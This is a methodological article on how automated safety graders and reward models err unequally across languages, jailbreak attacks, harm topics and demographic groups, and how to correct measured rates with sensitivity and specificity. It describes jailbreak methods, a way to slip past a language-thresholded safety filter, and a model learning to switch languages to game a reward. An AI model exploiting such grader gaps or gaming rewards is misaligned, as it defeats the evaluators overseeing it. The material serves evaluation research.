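The samples are small, with 93 malicious requests, 38 hidden instructions and 25 tasks of the last type. The true gaps could all be due to chance, and so could some of the differences in bias. The difference in the last row is harder to attribute to chance, because the grader passed 11 more of the 25 English runs than people did, but only about three more of the Japanese ones. No single "English bias" or "Japanese bias" describes all six rows. An evaluator who measured the bias on malicious requests and subtracted it from the results on hidden instructions would have made those results less accurate, because the grader was too lenient with agent A on malicious requests and far too strict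 on hidden instructions.

The two graders disagreed with people about as often in French as in English. On fraud tasks, they disagreed on 10% and 14% of French runs, compared with 12% and 16% of English runs. On leak tasks, the rates were 20% and 34% in both languages. Similar rates make it more plausible that the graders' biases cancel when the languages are compared, but the rates could also be similar if the graders were too lenient in one language and too strict in the other.

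Some of these errors are simple to fix. The graders often misjudged whether a task was malicious. For example, they classified as harmless a task that asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one. The instructions had asked the graders to work out the type of task, even though the evaluators already knew it. The French team wrote a version of the instructions without this step and tried it as a proof of concept. Removing this unnecessary judgement should reduce error in every language, though not necessarily by the same amount.

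### Identical answers with unequal scores

In both joint tests, the models gave different answers in different languages, so the graders were not marking the same material. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* avoids this problem by using human translations of the same answers in 23 languages. Since the content is the same, the true gap between any two languages is zero, so any gap in the scores comes from the grader or from flaws in the translation.

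The study tests four language models prompted to give a score from 1 to 5 and four reward models, which are trained to rate responses with a single number. The prompted models gave the same answers an average of 3.71 in Hindi, 3.25 in English and 3.20 in Italian. On average, the reward models scored English lowest of all 23 languages. They tended to give higher scores to languages with less web text, with a rank correlation of −0.81.

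A half-point difference on a five-point scale can have a large effect when evaluators accept every response above a threshold. With the threshold at the median score, the reward models' acceptance rates in the most and least favoured languages differed by 33 percentage points on average, and by 43 on the hardest chat questions. On safety prompts, one reward model accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. One of these answers accepted the premise of a loaded question about why free speech leads to hate speech. It scored −4.51 in English, below the threshold, and +3.57 in Ukrainian, above it.

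These figures are close to a worst case because they compare the two most extreme of 23 languages, and because many scores lie near the median, so a small shift moves many answers across the threshold. Two typical languages, or a stricter threshold, would probably give a smaller gap. But even a third of this effect would exceed most of the safety differences between languages that the institutes reported.

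Researchers usually validate graders by pairwise accuracy (how often the grader scores the better of two answers higher), which does not detect such shifts. The study's abstract reports accuracy above 90%, but only some graders reached that level, and only on some tasks. Accuracy averaged over languages ranged from 80% to 91% depending on the grader. Some graders are also worse at ranking answers in certain languages. For example, one reward model ranked only 56% of Hebrew chat pairs correctly.

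The shift cancels only when both answers in a pair are in the same language. If an evaluator compares a Hindi answer with an English one, the shift favors the Hindi answer. According to the study, training a model on such scores could teach it to switch languages to get a higher reward.

The pattern also appeared in two other prompted models. On safety prompts, the acceptance gap was 20 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 33 points for Qwen3-32B. Much stronger models are now available and may have a smaller bias, but an evaluator would have to test them to find out.

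Not every grader is more generous outside English. An older example is Perspective API, a Google service that scores online comments for toxicity. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* cites a 2024 finding by Nogara and colleagues that it would moderate roughly four times as many German tweets as English translations of the same tweets. The classifier was harsher on German, one of the best-resourced languages, than on English, so an evaluator can't infer the direction of the bias from the language alone.

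### Is the grader's uncertainty to blame?

Graders give higher scores in languages they are less proficient in, possibly because they are less certain what a good answer looks like and so apply a lower standard.

To test this, *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* measures each answer's total surprisal under the language model underlying each reward model. The surprisal of a token (a word or part of a word) is the negative logarithm of the probability the language model assigns to it. For one of the models, the same answers had 2.6 times as much total surprisal in Hebrew as in English. The average per token was almost the same in both languages, and the total was higher in Hebrew because the tokenizer splits Hebrew text into more tokens.

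Languages with more surprising answers got higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81 across the 23 languages. Other measures of uncertainty showed the same pattern. For example, when two prompted models judged each answer five times, their judgements varied more in the languages they scored higher.

Uncertainty does not seem to be the whole explanation, because knowing an answer's language still helped to predict its score, even after accounting for its surprise, in 15 of 16 combinations of reward model and task type. Within a single language, more surprising answers got higher scores only some of the time, though they should do so consistently if uncertainty were the whole explanation. One reward model gave more surprising answers higher scores on safety prompts in all 23 languages, but lower scores on hard chat questions in all 23.

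So uncertainty is at most part of the cause, and the correlation of 0.81 is weaker evidence than it looks. Models are trained on less text in some languages, which makes those languages more surprising to them but could also affect the scores in other ways. A correlation across 23 averages can't separate these effects. An evaluator therefore can't correct the scores by measuring the grader's uncertainty.

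### Separate thresholds and translation

The obvious remedy is a different threshold for each language. The study tested an equivalent method, which subtracts from each score the amount by which that language's average exceeds the overall average. This reduced the mean acceptance gap from 33.4 to 11.6 points. Some of the gap remains because scores are more spread out in English than in Persian or Hindi, so a single threshold does not suit all three languages even after their averages are aligned. The graders also give particular answers higher scores in particular languages, which cannot be corrected by shifting all of a language's scores by the same amount.

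The 11.6-point figure is probably optimistic, because the study seems to have estimated the shifts from the same answers it used to test them. More importantly, the method worked only because the answers were equally good in every language. In a real safety test, a model may behave worse in Hindi, and shifting the Hindi scores to match the English average would remove that real difference along with the grader's error. The evaluator should instead estimate the shift from translated answers of equal quality, or from responses with trusted labels, and then apply it to the test.

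Separate thresholds also require the evaluator to know which language a response is in. The study ran a standard language detector on safety prompts that wrap Hindi content in English, and the detector labelled 44% of them as English. For the reward model in this experiment, the threshold was −22.06 for English and −13.45 for Hindi, so mislabelled prompts were held to a much lower threshold. The acceptance rate rose from 50% to 75%.

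An attacker could exploit this to get past a safety filter. Evaluators choose their own prompts, so they are less exposed to deliberate tricks, but they can't choose the language of the response. In the ten-language test, one model answered 42% of Cantonese prompts in a mix of Cantonese and Mandarin. It's unclear which threshold should apply to those answers.

Another option is to translate every response into English before grading it. The evaluator could then use one threshold, and the grader would work in the language it probably knows best. But the translation may change what made the response harmful or harmless. In the ten-language test, a Malay translation turned a request to "forge" handwriting into one to "copy" it, which affected the model's answer. A similar error in a translated response could change the grader's verdict.

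A translator might also make a vague or garbled response clearer than it was, which matters in languages such as Telugu, where the models sometimes produced nonsense. A grader's error rates on ordinary English may not apply to English translated from Telugu. Grading the translation may still be better than grading the original, but an evaluator would have to check this with trusted labels for translated responses from each language.

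### Consistent verdicts and correct verdicts

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, examined whether graders give the same verdict on the same answer in different languages. They tested five models on five kinds of task, covering 25 languages in total. They measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, treating each language as a separate rater. Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. They report an average of about 0.3, although the values in their main table average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for scores from 1 to 5.

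Low consistency does not necessarily produce a false gap between languages. All the answers in the study were correct reference answers, so a perfect grader would have accepted every one. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers to a set of reading questions in 11 languages, but its kappa was only 0.14. It made few mistakes, and they tended to be on different questions in different languages. If it made the same number of mistakes in each language, the languages would still get the same score.

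High consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy either. The highest kappa in the study was 0.54, for GPT-4o's verdicts on summaries, yet GPT-4o accepted only 65.6% of those summaries, all of which were supposed to be correct. A grader that rejected the same third of correct answers in every language would be perfectly consistent, but its sensitivity, with "correct" as the positive label, would be only two-thirds in every language.

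Kappa therefore can't replace sensitivity and specificity in each language. Fu and Liu's data also can't be used to estimate how often the graders accept wrong answers, because the study contained none. The results are still a good reason to suspect grading problems in some languages. On the reading questions, verdicts in Spanish and German agreed moderately well with those in English, with kappas between 0.30 and 0.61. On maths questions, one model's verdicts in Telugu agreed with its verdicts in English no better than chance, with a kappa of 0.002.

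Some popular remedies did little to improve consistency. Larger models were not reliably more consistent than smaller ones, and a model trained for multilingual use did no better than general ones. Asking GPT-4o to explain its scores raised kappa slightly, from 0.25 to 0.32 on reading questions and from 0.11 to 0.13 on translations.

Fu and Liu propose taking a majority vote of three open-weight models. They compare the vote with the least consistent of the three, a weak baseline, and it does better in eight of ten comparisons. In their tables, the vote is more consistent than the best single model in only two of the ten.

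Voting also can't remove an error that all the graders share. In the study of 23 languages, nearly every grader gave Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic some of its highest scores, and in the agent test both graders were too lenient in most languages. A panel of such graders would give more consistent verdicts, but the measured gap between languages would still be wrong. A panel is more useful when its members make different mistakes, and checking whether they do requires trusted labels in each language.

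Few researchers seem to collect enough of these labels. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveys papers in the ACL Anthology, a large archive of research on language processing. A search of titles and abstracts found 650 papers that mentioned language models as judges. Only 49 of these also mentioned multilingual work or languages with little training text, and 33 of the 49 used a model to grade outputs. The search probably missed some multilingual papers, since a paper can test several languages without saying so in the abstract.

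The survey criticises these papers for trusting graders too much and for relying on a single one. Only one of the 33 combined the verdicts of several different graders. Another paper found in the search rejected model graders altogether because they were unreliable in languages with little training text. More than half of the 33 compared their grader with human or other trusted labels, but the survey required this comparison in only one language, so a paper that checked its grader only in Spanish and then used it in ten languages would count.

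## Grader error that differs by attack, topic and writer

Unequal grader error also affects comparisons between jailbreaks, kinds of harm, models or people within a single language. Researchers rank jailbreaks by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests the model complied with. A grader usually decides whether the model complied.

### Attacks and the models they target

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checks safety graders against 6,642 human labels. The researchers gave 100 harmful requests to four open-weight models, either unchanged or with one of four automated attacks. People rated the responses from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and paid other people to label the rest. They reviewed 90 labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether the response was harmful.

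The researchers then tested four graders on 2,746 of these responses, chosen so that half were harmful for every combination of attack and model. Guessing would get 50% right. One grader got 45% right on Llama-3.1-8B's responses to unchanged requests, and 58% on those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. All four graders averaged close to 50%, and they generally did slightly worse on responses from the smaller models.

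When half the responses in a sample are harmful, Youden's J is twice the accuracy minus 1, so J was −0.10 for Llama and 0.16 for Gemma. If two attacks had the same error rates and a J of 0.16, a true difference of 30 points between them would appear as about 5 points. A negative J would reverse the difference. Each combination had about 137 responses on average, so each accuracy could easily be off by eight points, and the result for Llama is not clearly worse than guessing.

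Separate thresholds for each attack would not help much. On Llama's responses, the chance that one of the graders scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack. A grader that ranks responses this poorly will make many mistakes at any threshold.

However, these cases were unusually hard. To save money, the researchers showed people only responses that another grader, StrongREJECT, had already flagged, which removed most of the obvious refusals. Suppose a grader sees 1,000 responses and correctly labels the 800 that are obvious refusals. Half of the other 200 are harmful, and the grader guesses on all 200. Its specificity is 0.50 on those 200 but 0.94 on the full set. The "coin flip" in the title therefore describes the hard cases and is weak evidence of the graders' accuracy on a full test.

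The selection also means that nobody labelled the responses StrongREJECT had not flagged, so the study can't show how many harmful responses it missed under each attack. It is also unclear how often StrongREJECT's flags were right, because the paper's figures conflict. By its counts, people judged 1,437 of the 6,642 responses harmful, which is 22%, but the paper prints the share as 78%. The lower figure is more plausible because the paper also reports fewer responses at higher harm ratings.

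Some of the measured error may come from different definitions of harm. People labelled a response harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work. A grader that looks for useful instructions would label these failed attempts differently, and some attacks may produce more of them than others.

Even with these limits, the labels cast doubt on published rankings of attacks. In one comparison, an attack called Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate, but it came last after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the grader's precision on that attack. This correction removes false alarms but doesn't add back successes that the grader missed. Suppose a grader marks 60% of attempts as successes and is right about half of them. The corrected rate is 30%, but if a quarter of the attempts marked as failures were really successes, the true rate is 40%.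 An attack whose successes are hard to recognise could therefore still rank too low after the correction.

### Three graders and three rankings

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) scored eight attacks on three small models with three graders. The graders were a keyword rule that counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success, a classifier trained on human preferences, and the language model Qwen3-30B with written scoring instructions. The table gives success rates for four of the attacks, averaged over the three models, with 50 requests per model.

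| Kind of attack | Keyword rule | Classifier | Qwen3 grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages with little training text | 96% | 63% | 3% |
| Automated rephrasing (PAIR) | 91% | 46% | 21% |
| Persuasive wording | 62% | 7% | 53% |
| Fictional scenarios | 66% | 0% | 37% |

Using languages with little training text was the most effective of the eight attacks according to the keyword rule and the classifier, but the least effective according to Qwen3. Its success rate was 50% to 80% under the classifier and 0% to 6% under Qwen3, depending on the model attacked. The classifier gave much lower rates than Qwen3 for persuasive wording and fictional scenarios, so neither grader was stricter for every attack.

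The study has no reference labels, so these figures show that the graders disagree but not which of them is wrong. The graders may define success differently. They also didn't always judge the same response, because several attacks produced more than one response per request and each grader chose among them differently.

In an informal check, Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 responses that one model, Vicuna, gave to the low-resource-language attack. They found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The classifier had counted 40 of the 50 as successes, so at least 21 of those were bare translations. If a bare translation is a failure, the true success rate was at most 38%, compared with the classifier's 80%. Qwen3's 6% is within that limit but could still be too low.

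The Qwen3 grader may also have been biased towards two of the attacks, because the same model wrote the persuasive wording for one and guided the search in the other. It gave the persuasive attack a success rate of 100% on Vicuna, while the classifier gave it 18%. Without reference labels, nobody can tell whether such bias contributed to the gap.

The number of attempts can create unequal error even if a grader is equally accurate on every response, because researchers usually count a request as a success if the grader flags any of the responses to it. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a grader with a specificity of 0.99, which wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses. If an attack never works but gets 50 attempts per request, and the grader's mistakes are independent, it will appear to succeed on 39.5% of requests. An equally useless attack with one attempt per request will appear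 to succeed on 1%, a false difference of more than 38 percentage points.

In one experiment, they sent 50 unchanged requests to Llama 2. When they sent each request once, the success rate was zero by all three graders. When they sent each one 100 times, it was 100% by the keyword rule, 80% by the classifier and 50% by Qwen3. One author's rough reading of the responses put the rate at 42%. So repetition produced some real successes, but the keyword rule's rate was more than twice the author's estimate. A fair comparison gives every attack the same number of attempts, and the evaluator should check the grader's final verdict on each request as well as its labels for single responses.

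*A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. If a third of flagged responses are truly harmful and the errors are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one of five flagged responses is truly harmful. The gain will probably be smaller, because a grader that mislabels one response to a request is likely to mislabel similar ones.

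### Apologies and other matters of style

Attacks often change the style of a response as well as its content, and style alone can change a grader's verdict. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested the effect of style with 11 graders and 2,303 pairs of responses to prompts about safety. The graders had to choose the safer response in each pair or declare a tie.

In one test, graders compared a response with a copy that was identical except for an added apology and refusal at the start. A harmful response was still harmful with the addition, so the right verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo favored the apologetic copy by 97 percentage points, measured as the copy's share of wins minus its share of losses. GPT-4o favored it by 83 points. Cohere's Command R favored the version without the apology by 49 points, and the larger Command R Plus was nearly neutral.

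The other test was closer to a real evaluation. The graders compared responses from two different models, and the researchers added the apology to every response from one of them. This changed that model's win rate by more than two points for nine of the 11 graders. The win rate rose by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the grader and fell by 8 with Command R.

The groups here are the two models being compared, and grader error could distort the finding of which is safer. A model that habitually apologises before complying would look safer than an equally harmful model that complies at once. If it apologised only some of the time, it would gain less than 15 points, but even a few points can reverse the ranking of two similar models.

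Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also found that graders favoured whichever response came first, or whichever came second, by up to 29 points. This effect is larger but easier to remove, because the evaluator can show every pair in both orders and average the results. Averaging does not remove the effect of apologies, because the apology is in the same model's response in either order.

A grader's agreement with people is a poor predictor of whether it has this problem. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had people label the same pairs, and the graders matched those labels 62% to 71% of the time. Command R Plus agreed with people least, but apologies barely affected its judgments. Llama 3 70B agreed most, yet it favored the apologetic copy by 66 points in the test with identical content.

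This may happen because apologies usually accompany safe responses. If 80% of the safe responses in a validation sample contain an apology, a grader could agree with people quite well just by looking for apologies. It would then mark as safe the harmful responses of a model that apologises and complies anyway. In the ten-language safety test, the grader made a similar mistake with responses that began with a warning and then helped. An evaluator can check for this by measuring the grader's sensitivity separately on harmful responses that open with an apology or a warning.

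Other style changes had smaller effects. Adding a fake source to one model's responses lowered its win rate by up to 8 points, and making them wordier changed it by about 2 points at most. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that a change in output style could raise the share of harmful responses that a grader missed by as much as 24 percentage points. If 30% of responses in each of two groups are harmful, and the grader's sensitivity differs by 24 points between the groups, it will report a false gap of about 7 points in their rates of harmful responses.

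A panel of graders can reduce the effect of apologies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant took a majority vote of three models, chosen partly because some of their biases ran in opposite directions. The panel was less sensitive to style than most single graders, but apologies still affected it, and choosing the models required knowing their biases in advance. A panel also can't fix errors that most of its graders share, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which its graders were almost unanimous and usually wrong.

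### Harm categories

Reports often say that a model is safer on one topic than another, for example that it handles violence better than self-harm. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's data suggest that graders are more reliable on some topics than others. The 11 graders agreed with people on 66% to 78% of pairs about child sexual abuse material, but on only 47% to 59% of pairs about self-harm and 50% to 61% of pairs about misinformation.

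At least part of this difference could come from the reference labels. Outside specialists labelled the child-abuse pairs and agreed with each other 97% of the time, while in-house annotators labelled the other categories. If people find it harder to say which of two self-harm responses is safer, even a perfect grader would agree with their labels less often. The self-harm figures come from only 108 pairs, so each could be off by about nine points. These agreement figures also don't show which topic the graders' errors make look safer.

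*A Coin Flip for Safety* also found that the graders' accuracy varied between harm categories, and even more between individual requests. When the researchers kept only the 41 requests that the graders judged most accurately, average accuracy rose from under 60% to 70%, and they offer those requests as a more reliable benchmark. It probably is more reliable for comparing attacks, but it could distort comparisons between topics. If subtle propaganda is harder to judge than explicit violence, dropping the hard requests will leave mostly blatant propaganda, and a model's score on those requests may not reflect how it handles subtler ones.

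Graders can disagree about topics that have no obvious right answer. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, used six graders to assess responses about regulated matters, such as financial advice, and about violence and other crimes. The graders mostly agreed on violence. On regulated advice, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged most responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice, while the other graders judged far more of them safe. An evaluator using Claude Haiku would therefore find responses about regulated matters much less safe, relative to responses about violence, than an evaluator using another grader would.

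Vishnubhotla and colleagues also translated each response into five languages and checked whether a grader's safety verdict stayed the same. They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.80 on violence and 0.46 on regulated advice, and Gemma 3 scored 0.75 and 0.29. The advice scores understate how consistent the graders were. Gemma's verdicts on advice matched across languages almost 99% of the time, but its alpha was low because Gemma called nearly every response safe. The study had no reference labels, so it can't show which grader was right about financial advice, and the right verdict may be a question of policy more than accuracy.

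### Stereotypes about gender and race

In 2024 OpenAI studied whether ChatGPT answers people differently depending on their names. The researchers sent the same real requests to ChatGPT with different names stored for the user, such as Ashley or Anthony. GPT-4o then graded pairs of responses without being told which name had received which. It judged whether giving one response to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype, and in which direction. For race, the researchers compared names common among Asian, Black and Hispanic Americans with names common among white Americans.

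OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), a summary for the public, reports that the grader agreed with people more than 90% of the time on gender and less often on race. It also reports that the grader found fewer harmful stereotypes about race than about gender. If the grader is worse at recognising racial stereotypes, it could find fewer of them even if they are just as common as gender stereotypes, so this difference may not mean that ChatGPT has less of a problem with race.

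The full paper, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), gives separate figures for each comparison. The researchers took about 50 pairs of responses per comparison, showed each pair to 40 paid raters, and averaged their answers. The table shows how often the grader's rating and the raters' average indicated a stereotype in the same direction, and how strongly the two were correlated.

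| Comparison | Same direction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 90.3% | 0.86 |
| Asian and white | 68.0% | 0.75 |
| Black and white | 74.0% | 0.67 |
| Hispanic and white | 41.8% | 0.34 |

Eloundou and colleagues consider the correlation more meaningful than agreement on direction, because many ratings were so close to zero that their direction was almost arbitrary. By either measure, the grader matched people best on gender and worst on stereotypes about Hispanic users. Given the sample sizes, agreement on direction is probably higher for gender than for any racial comparison, but the Asian and Black results can't be told apart.

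Suppose harmful stereotypes about gender and about race each appear in 0.08% of response pairs. If the grader detects 90% of the gender stereotypes and 50% of the racial ones, the measured rates will be 0.072% and 0.040%. Gender stereotypes would then seem almost twice as common, although the true rates are equal.

The study's method does remove one kind of grader error. ChatGPT's responses vary by chance, so a woman will sometimes get the stereotypically male response. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of expected ones. The subtraction also cancels the grader's false alarms if they are equally common in both directions. Missed stereotypes still lower the measured rate, and they lower it more for whichever group the grader judges less accurately.

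The grader could also err in the other direction. Eloundou and colleagues suspect that it is more sensitive than people are on some attributes. If it flags racial stereotypes where people see none, and mostly in the expected direction, the true rate for race is even lower than the reported one. The agreement figures can't show whether this happens, because they don't separate missed stereotypes from false alarms. In the version published at a 2025 conference, Eloundou and colleagues say the comparison between gender and race should be taken "with a grain of salt".

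At a rate of 0.08%, 10,000 random pairs would contain only about eight stereotypes, so a larger random sample wouldn't easily provide enough to study. The researchers instead chose pairs that covered the full range of the grader's ratings, which gave them enough apparent stereotypes. This sample overrepresents extreme cases, so its agreement rates don't apply directly to ordinary chats.

Eloundou and colleagues tried six other graders and concluded that none agreed with people substantially better than GPT-4o. That is true for gender, but for Hispanic names Llama 3.1 405B had a correlation of 0.69, twice that of GPT-4o. This suggests that the raters' answers contained a pattern a grader could detect, and that GPT-4o failed to detect much of it. Claude 3 Opus had a correlation of 0.62 for gender and zero for Hispanic names, so a comparison between gender and race using that grader would have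 been nearly meaningless.

The researchers found one serious error without using any human labels. In an early version of the study, they told the grader which group had received each response, and it labeled almost any difference a harmful stereotype. When they swapped the groups, it often gave the same pair the same label, which is a contradiction. Hiding the groups reduced the problem. Evaluators can run this kind of swap test in every group with little effort, although a grader that passes may still miss stereotypes.

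The same caution applies to the study's findings about style. The grader judged that users with female names got the simpler explanation in about 53% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. But its judgments of which response used simpler language matched people's only 58% of the time. In one example, the grader rated one response simpler with complete certainty, while people leaned slightly toward the other. With thousands of pairs, a three-point difference is not due to chance, so the grader was detecting some real difference between the responses, though it may not be one that people would call simplicity.

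### Essays by different groups of students

Testing companies faced this problem before AI safety researchers did, because they use automated graders to score essays by people from many backgrounds. ETS, which runs the GRE and TOEFL, developed a grader called e-rater that scores measurable features of an essay, such as grammar and vocabulary. *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2012) found that e-rater and human raters gave most groups similar average scores. One exception was test takers from mainland China, whose essays e-rater scored higher than human raters did. A comparison between countries based on e-rater alone would have overstated how well these test takers wrote, relative to the human scores.

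Language models can have the opposite bias. In *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays*, Johnson and Zhang (2024) had GPT-4o score about 13,000 essays by American school students on a six-point scale. On average, its scores were about 0.9 points lower than the human raters' for white, Black and Hispanic students and about 1.1 points lower for Asian American students, who averaged 4.3 from the human raters and 3.2 from GPT-4o.

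Only the extra 0.2 points affects comparisons between the groups, and it reduces the Asian American students' measured lead by that amount. The averages don't show why the scores differ. GPT-4o may have penalised something in these students' writing that people overlooked or valued, or the human raters may have been too generous.

Testing organisations check for such differences by comparing average automated and human scores within each group. *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012) describes the rules ETS used. The difference between the two averages, divided by the standard deviation of the scores, should be no more than 0.15 overall and no more than 0.10 in any group. The stricter limit for groups makes sense because a bias that affects only one group distorts every comparison with that group.

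Even this limit allows some distortion. If a grader scores one group 0.10 standard deviations too high and another 0.10 too low, both biases are within the limit, but the gap between the groups is off by 0.20. An evaluator comparing two groups should therefore also check the difference between their biases. On the GRE, ETS reduced the effect of e-rater's biases by using it only to check the human score, and a second person read the essay if the two scores were too far apart.

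## Correcting each group with its own sensitivity and specificity

An evaluator who has measured a grader's error rates in each group can use them to correct the comparison. The evaluator can invert the formula that turns a true rate into a judged rate, estimate the true rate in each group, and compare those estimates instead of the judged rates.

### Solving for the true rate

A group's judged rate equals its false-alarm rate (1 − specificity) plus J × true rate. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from both sides and dividing by J gives:

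true rate = (judged rate − false-alarm rate) / J

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Rogan and Gladen derived it for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), where they showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill.

In the running example, the grader judged 22.0% of the English responses harmful. It would flag 5% of responses even if none were harmful, and each percentage point of truly harmful responses raises the judged rate by J, or 0.85 points. The corrected rate is (22.0 − 5.0) / 0.85, or 20%, which is the true rate. In the second language, the grader judged 24.5% of responses harmful and J is 0.65, so the corrected rate is (24.5 − 5.0) / 0.65, or 30%. The correction widens the gap between the languages from 2.5 points to the true 10 points.

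If the evaluator uses the English error rates for both languages, the corrected rate in the second language is 19.5 / 0.85, or 22.9%. The gap is then 2.9 points, so the correction removes less than half a point of a 7.5-point error.

The correction depends on accurate error rates, so the reference labels have to be right. The harmful responses in a group's validation sample also have to be typical of that group's harmful responses, and the harmless ones typical of its harmless responses, although the sample can contain a larger share of harmful responses than the full test does. J can't be zero, because the judged rate would then be the same whatever the true rate was. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) point out that the formula still works for a test that is worse than chance, as long as its error rates are known. They recommend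 applying it separately within each group unless there is reason to think the error rates are equal.

The correction changes only the rates. It doesn't show which of the flagged responses were false alarms or which harmful ones the grader missed.

### More than two labels

When a grader chooses between several labels, such as "refused", "partly complied" and "fully complied", the evaluator needs a table showing how often the grader gives each label for each true label. Suppose the true shares are 60%, 20% and 20%. The grader labels 95% of refusals correctly and the other 5% as partial compliance. It labels half of the partly compliant responses correctly, 40% as refusals and 10% as full compliance. It labels 90% of the fully compliant responses correctly and the rest as partial compliance.

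The judged share of refusals is then 0.95 × 60% + 0.40 × 20%, or 65%. The same calculation gives 15% for partial compliance and 20% for full compliance. These are three equations in three unknown true shares, and solving them gives 60%, 20% and 20%. In matrix notation, the judged shares are the error matrix times the true shares, so multiplying the judged shares by the inverse of the error matrix recovers the true shares. With two labels, this reduces to the Rogan-Gladen formula.

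The number of error rates to estimate grows quickly with the number of labels. Two labels require two, three require six, and six require 30. Lee and colleagues simulated a grader that scored 1,000 conference papers on a six-point scale and tended to avoid extreme scores. It gave "weak accept" to about 312 papers on average, when the true number was 250. Correcting with 200 labelled papers brought the average down to about 265. But the corrected counts varied much more between runs, and for "weak reject" the corrected average was nearly as far from the truth as the raw one. Only about ten of the 200 labelled papers would have been true "strong rejects", which is very few for estimating how the grader scores them. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare labels, or assuming that a grader only confuses neighbouring scores.

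### How uncertain is a corrected gap?

So far the error rates in the running example have been known exactly. In practice the evaluator estimates them, which adds uncertainty. According to Edwards and colleagues, Rogan and Gladen's paper already included a formula for the variance of the corrected rate. It adds three terms and divides the total by J squared:

- judged rate × (1 − judged rate) / number of graded responses
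- (1 − true rate)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / number of harmless responses in the validation sample
- (true rate)² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / number of harmful responses in the validation sample

Suppose the evaluator grades 1,000 responses per language and has people label a separate random sample of 200 per language. The English sample will contain about 40 harmful responses and 160 harmless ones, and the second-language sample will contain about 60 harmful and 140 harmless. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is 2.5 points in English and 4.0 in the second language. Adding the two variances gives the gap a standard error of 4.7 points, so its 95% confidence interval is 10 ± 9.2 points.

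This interval is wide and barely excludes zero. The raw gap, 2.5 points plus or minus 3.7, looks more precise, but its interval excludes the true value.

Grading more responses would help little, because about 70% of the variance comes from the validation samples, and a third of it from the 60 harmful responses labelled in the second language. With unlimited graded responses, the margin would still be 7.7 points. If the evaluator treated the estimated error rates as exact, the margin would appear to be only 5.1 points. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, criticise this practice in Covid-19 surveys, since researchers never know a test's error rates with certainty.

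The evaluator could also ignore the grader and compare the human labels directly. With 200 random labels per language, this gives a difference of 10 points, plus or minus 8.4, which is slightly more precise than the corrected estimate. The Rogan-Gladen formula uses the validation sample only to estimate the grader's error rates and ignores the share of harmful responses in it. This discards useful information if the sample is random, but it helps if people deliberately labelled extra harmful responses, because the sample's share then doesn't reflect the true rate.

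Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats using the same human labels alone. Even with unlimited graded responses, a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above about 85%, and higher still if the true rate is far from one half. For a true rate of 20%, both must be above about 89%. They tested seven graders, including Claude Opus 4.6, on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. None of the seven was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier set of comparisons.

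The interval also needs care when there are few labels. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's original interval performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation. Lee and colleagues use a later version that adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, so that a sensitivity estimated from ten responses cannot be exactly 100%. They simulated a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, with 1,000 graded responses and 200 labelled ones. The adjusted 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, whatever that rate was. Intervals around the raw judged rate almost never contained it, except at a few true rates where the grader's errors cancelled.

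Removing bias can make a comparison worse if the correction adds too much noise. Lee and colleagues used graders to rank six models and checked how often the order matched the one from human votes, over 100 random splits of the data. With 10% of the data used for calibration and Gemini 3 Flash as the grader, the raw rates never gave the right order, while the corrected rates did in 37% of splits. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, the raw rates gave the right order in 86% of splits and the corrected rates in only 46%. When 40% of the data was used for calibration, the correction helped GPT-4.1 too, giving the right order in 75% of splits compared with 61% for the raw rates.

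### Impossible estimates and weak graders

The corrected rate is negative when the judged rate is lower than the estimated false-alarm rate, and above 100% when the judged rate is higher than the estimated sensitivity.

Edwards and colleagues corrected a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. A separate study had found one false positive among 32 women without HIV, which put the specificity at 0.969. The corrected rate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance came from estimating specificity on only 32 women. A second false positive among them would have made the corrected rate negative.

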